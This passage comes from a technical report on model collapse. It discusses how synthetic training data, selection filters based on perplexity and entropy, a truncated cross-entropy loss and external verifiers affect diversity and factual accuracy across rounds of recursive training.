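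Even if a model's error stays bounded, it can be higher than it would be without synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can add so much synthetic text that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that a little synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping, and according to *Context Collapse* the proof applies to shares as small as 0.1%.

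The number of real examples matters as well as their share. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of real and generated answers to user requests. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the error on real data. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it, and a purely real dataset could do better than a mixture with ten times as many real examples. After an alarm, removing synthetic text may therefore help more than collecting more human text. The seed fault in this project's code may have affected these generated answers too, which would make synthetic data look less useful than it is.

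*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes between accumulating historical data and adding real data in each round. An archive can restore old words and facts, but a model can learn about recent events only from new text.

### Choosing which generated text to keep

If human text is scarce, developers can be more selective about what they train on. Gambetta and colleagues reasoned that training on text a model already predicts well reinforces its existing patterns. In each round, they therefore computed the current model's perplexity on every document in a pool of human and generated text, then trained on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity.

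Over ten rounds, this rule kept next-token probabilities less concentrated than any of the three alternatives tested. It also gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, a test where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, slightly ahead of training on randomly chosen human documents. But nearly all the documents it selected were human-written, so much of the benefit may have come from finding the human text in the pool. That is useful when the human text is unlabelled, but it can't be done if the pool contains none.

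A separate test suggests that differences in perplexity also matter among generated documents. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 generated documents into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on each group. Models trained on higher-perplexity groups made less concentrated predictions. The test covered only one round of training. They also suggest an upper limit on perplexity to exclude random text, which would score highest.

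Mitchell tested filters in a loop with no human text. In each of six generations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them became training text for the next. Mitchell chose the 40 at random in one run, by highest next-token entropy in another, and by highest match-length estimate of the entropy rate in a third. The percentages are changes relative to random selection.

| Measure at generation 6 | Random | Next-token entropy filter | Match-length filter |
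|---|---|---|---|
| Match-length estimate, bits per word | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word phrases | – | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | – | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | – | −3% | −19% |

The match-length filter's gains were all statistically significant. The next-token entropy filter produced a significant gain in only one of the four measures, the match-length estimate. This is probably because one round of fine-tuning made the documents' next-token entropies almost identical, so ranking by them was close to choosing at random.

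A filter can fail to improve even the measure it selects for. Mitchell also ran the loop with a filter that kept the documents with the fewest repeated four-word phrases, and after six generations the model's output was no less repetitive than with random selection. Mitchell cites a worse case from Guo and colleagues, in which selecting sentences for grammatical acceptability sped up the loss of diversity.

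### Ignoring confident predictions

*ForTIFAI* changes the training loss instead of the training data. The usual loss for each token is its surprisal. The proposed loss, truncated cross-entropy, is the same, except that it is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability above a threshold. The tests used a threshold of 0.9.

In the four-token example, the narrowed model gives "river" a probability of 0.97 and "quarry" 0.01. Under truncated cross-entropy, another "river" in the training text has no direct effect on the model, while a "quarry" has its full effect. Repeating a word that the model already rates as very likely therefore no longer directly raises that word's probability.

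Unlike most studies of filters, *ForTIFAI* tests models on facts from the training text. A model answers a question correctly if it assigns a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one, so guessing scores 50%. After five rounds in which models regenerated the old text and developers added new human text, models trained with truncated cross-entropy scored 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher than those trained with the usual loss. The comparison covers two datasets and two models of about one billion parameters each.

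On Wikipedia text, a gap of 0.5 to 0.8 points existed before any synthetic data entered training, so part of the gain is a general improvement rather than protection from recursive training. The size of the delay is also uncertain. The new loss extends the time before accuracy on the oldest facts falls below 75% by a factor of more than 2.3 according to the abstract, but 1.7 according to the conclusion.

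This loss also changes what an entropy alarm measures. If the loss keeps the top token's probability near 0.9, the entropy in that context stays at about 0.47 bits or higher, whether or not the top token is right. Thresholds from runs with the usual loss would no longer apply.

### When the indicator becomes the target

A warning sign becomes less informative once developers use it to choose training text. Low diversity may be a symptom of damage, but after developers have selected text for diversity, a high score may show only that the filter worked. In the experiment by Gambetta and colleagues, selecting documents for word-frequency entropy produced the highest word-frequency entropy, as expected, but not the highest HellaSwag accuracy.

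Mitchell's results show the gap more clearly. HellaSwag accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three runs, so the more varied text did not prevent the drop. Scores on the MMLU exam questions ended almost the same across the runs, and none had declined significantly since generation 0. The test therefore could not show whether a filter prevents the loss of facts, only that six generations of filtering did no measurable harm to factual knowledge.

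The match-length filter made the documents slightly more like one another. Its score doesn't reflect this because it measures only the variety within each document. Self-BLEU, which measures similarity between documents, was 0.086, compared with 0.075 under random selection. But an automatic judge rated the documents a little better at following instructions, so the gain in variety within documents didn't come from incoherent text.

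Selecting for surprise could favour errors. If a model gives the true date of an event a probability of 0.9 and a false date 0.01, their surprisals are 0.15 and 6.6 bits. All else being equal, the document with the false date ranks higher. None of these filter experiments included a check for false statements in the selected documents, so we don't know how often this happens.

Anyone who filters on one measure should monitor with others that are chosen in advance and not used for filtering. The most useful are reference perplexity on text outside the pool and scores on a factual test set, because a filter can't improve them just by picking unusual documents. The alarm threshold for the measure used in filtering also needs to be recalibrated.

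### Checking generated text against an outside source

A more direct way to protect facts is to verify generated text before training on it. The verifier can be a person, a stronger model or a program that compares claims with a database. Mitchell summarises two studies of this approach. Feng and colleagues argue that training on more and more synthetic data requires such a verifier. Yi and colleagues find that, in the long run, the model moves towards what the verifier accepts as correct, which matches the truth only if the verifier is perfect.

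The earlier bridge example shows how quickly this can happen. The model gives the right year, 1881, in 30% of samples and 1874 in 40%. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the answers it treats as correct and 10% of the others, and each new model gives answers in the same proportions as the accepted ones. If the verifier treats 1881 as correct, the right answer rises from 30% to 79% after one round and 97% after two. If it treats 1874 as correct, that wrong answer rises from 40% to 86% and then 98%.

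Acceptance rates don't distinguish these cases, because in both the verifier accepts more of the model's answers each round, which looks like progress. Semantic entropy also falls in both, so it can't reveal a mistaken verifier. A verifier can also do harm by rejecting unfamiliar but correct statements, which removes the rare facts that recursive training already tends to lose.

The model that verifies the text should not also grade the factual tests, because its mistakes would then count as right answers. People can check a random sample of both accepted and rejected text against original sources, with extra attention to rare subjects. Programs can check arithmetic and code that has reliable tests, which makes verification less dependent on another model, but most statements in ordinary prose can't be checked this way.
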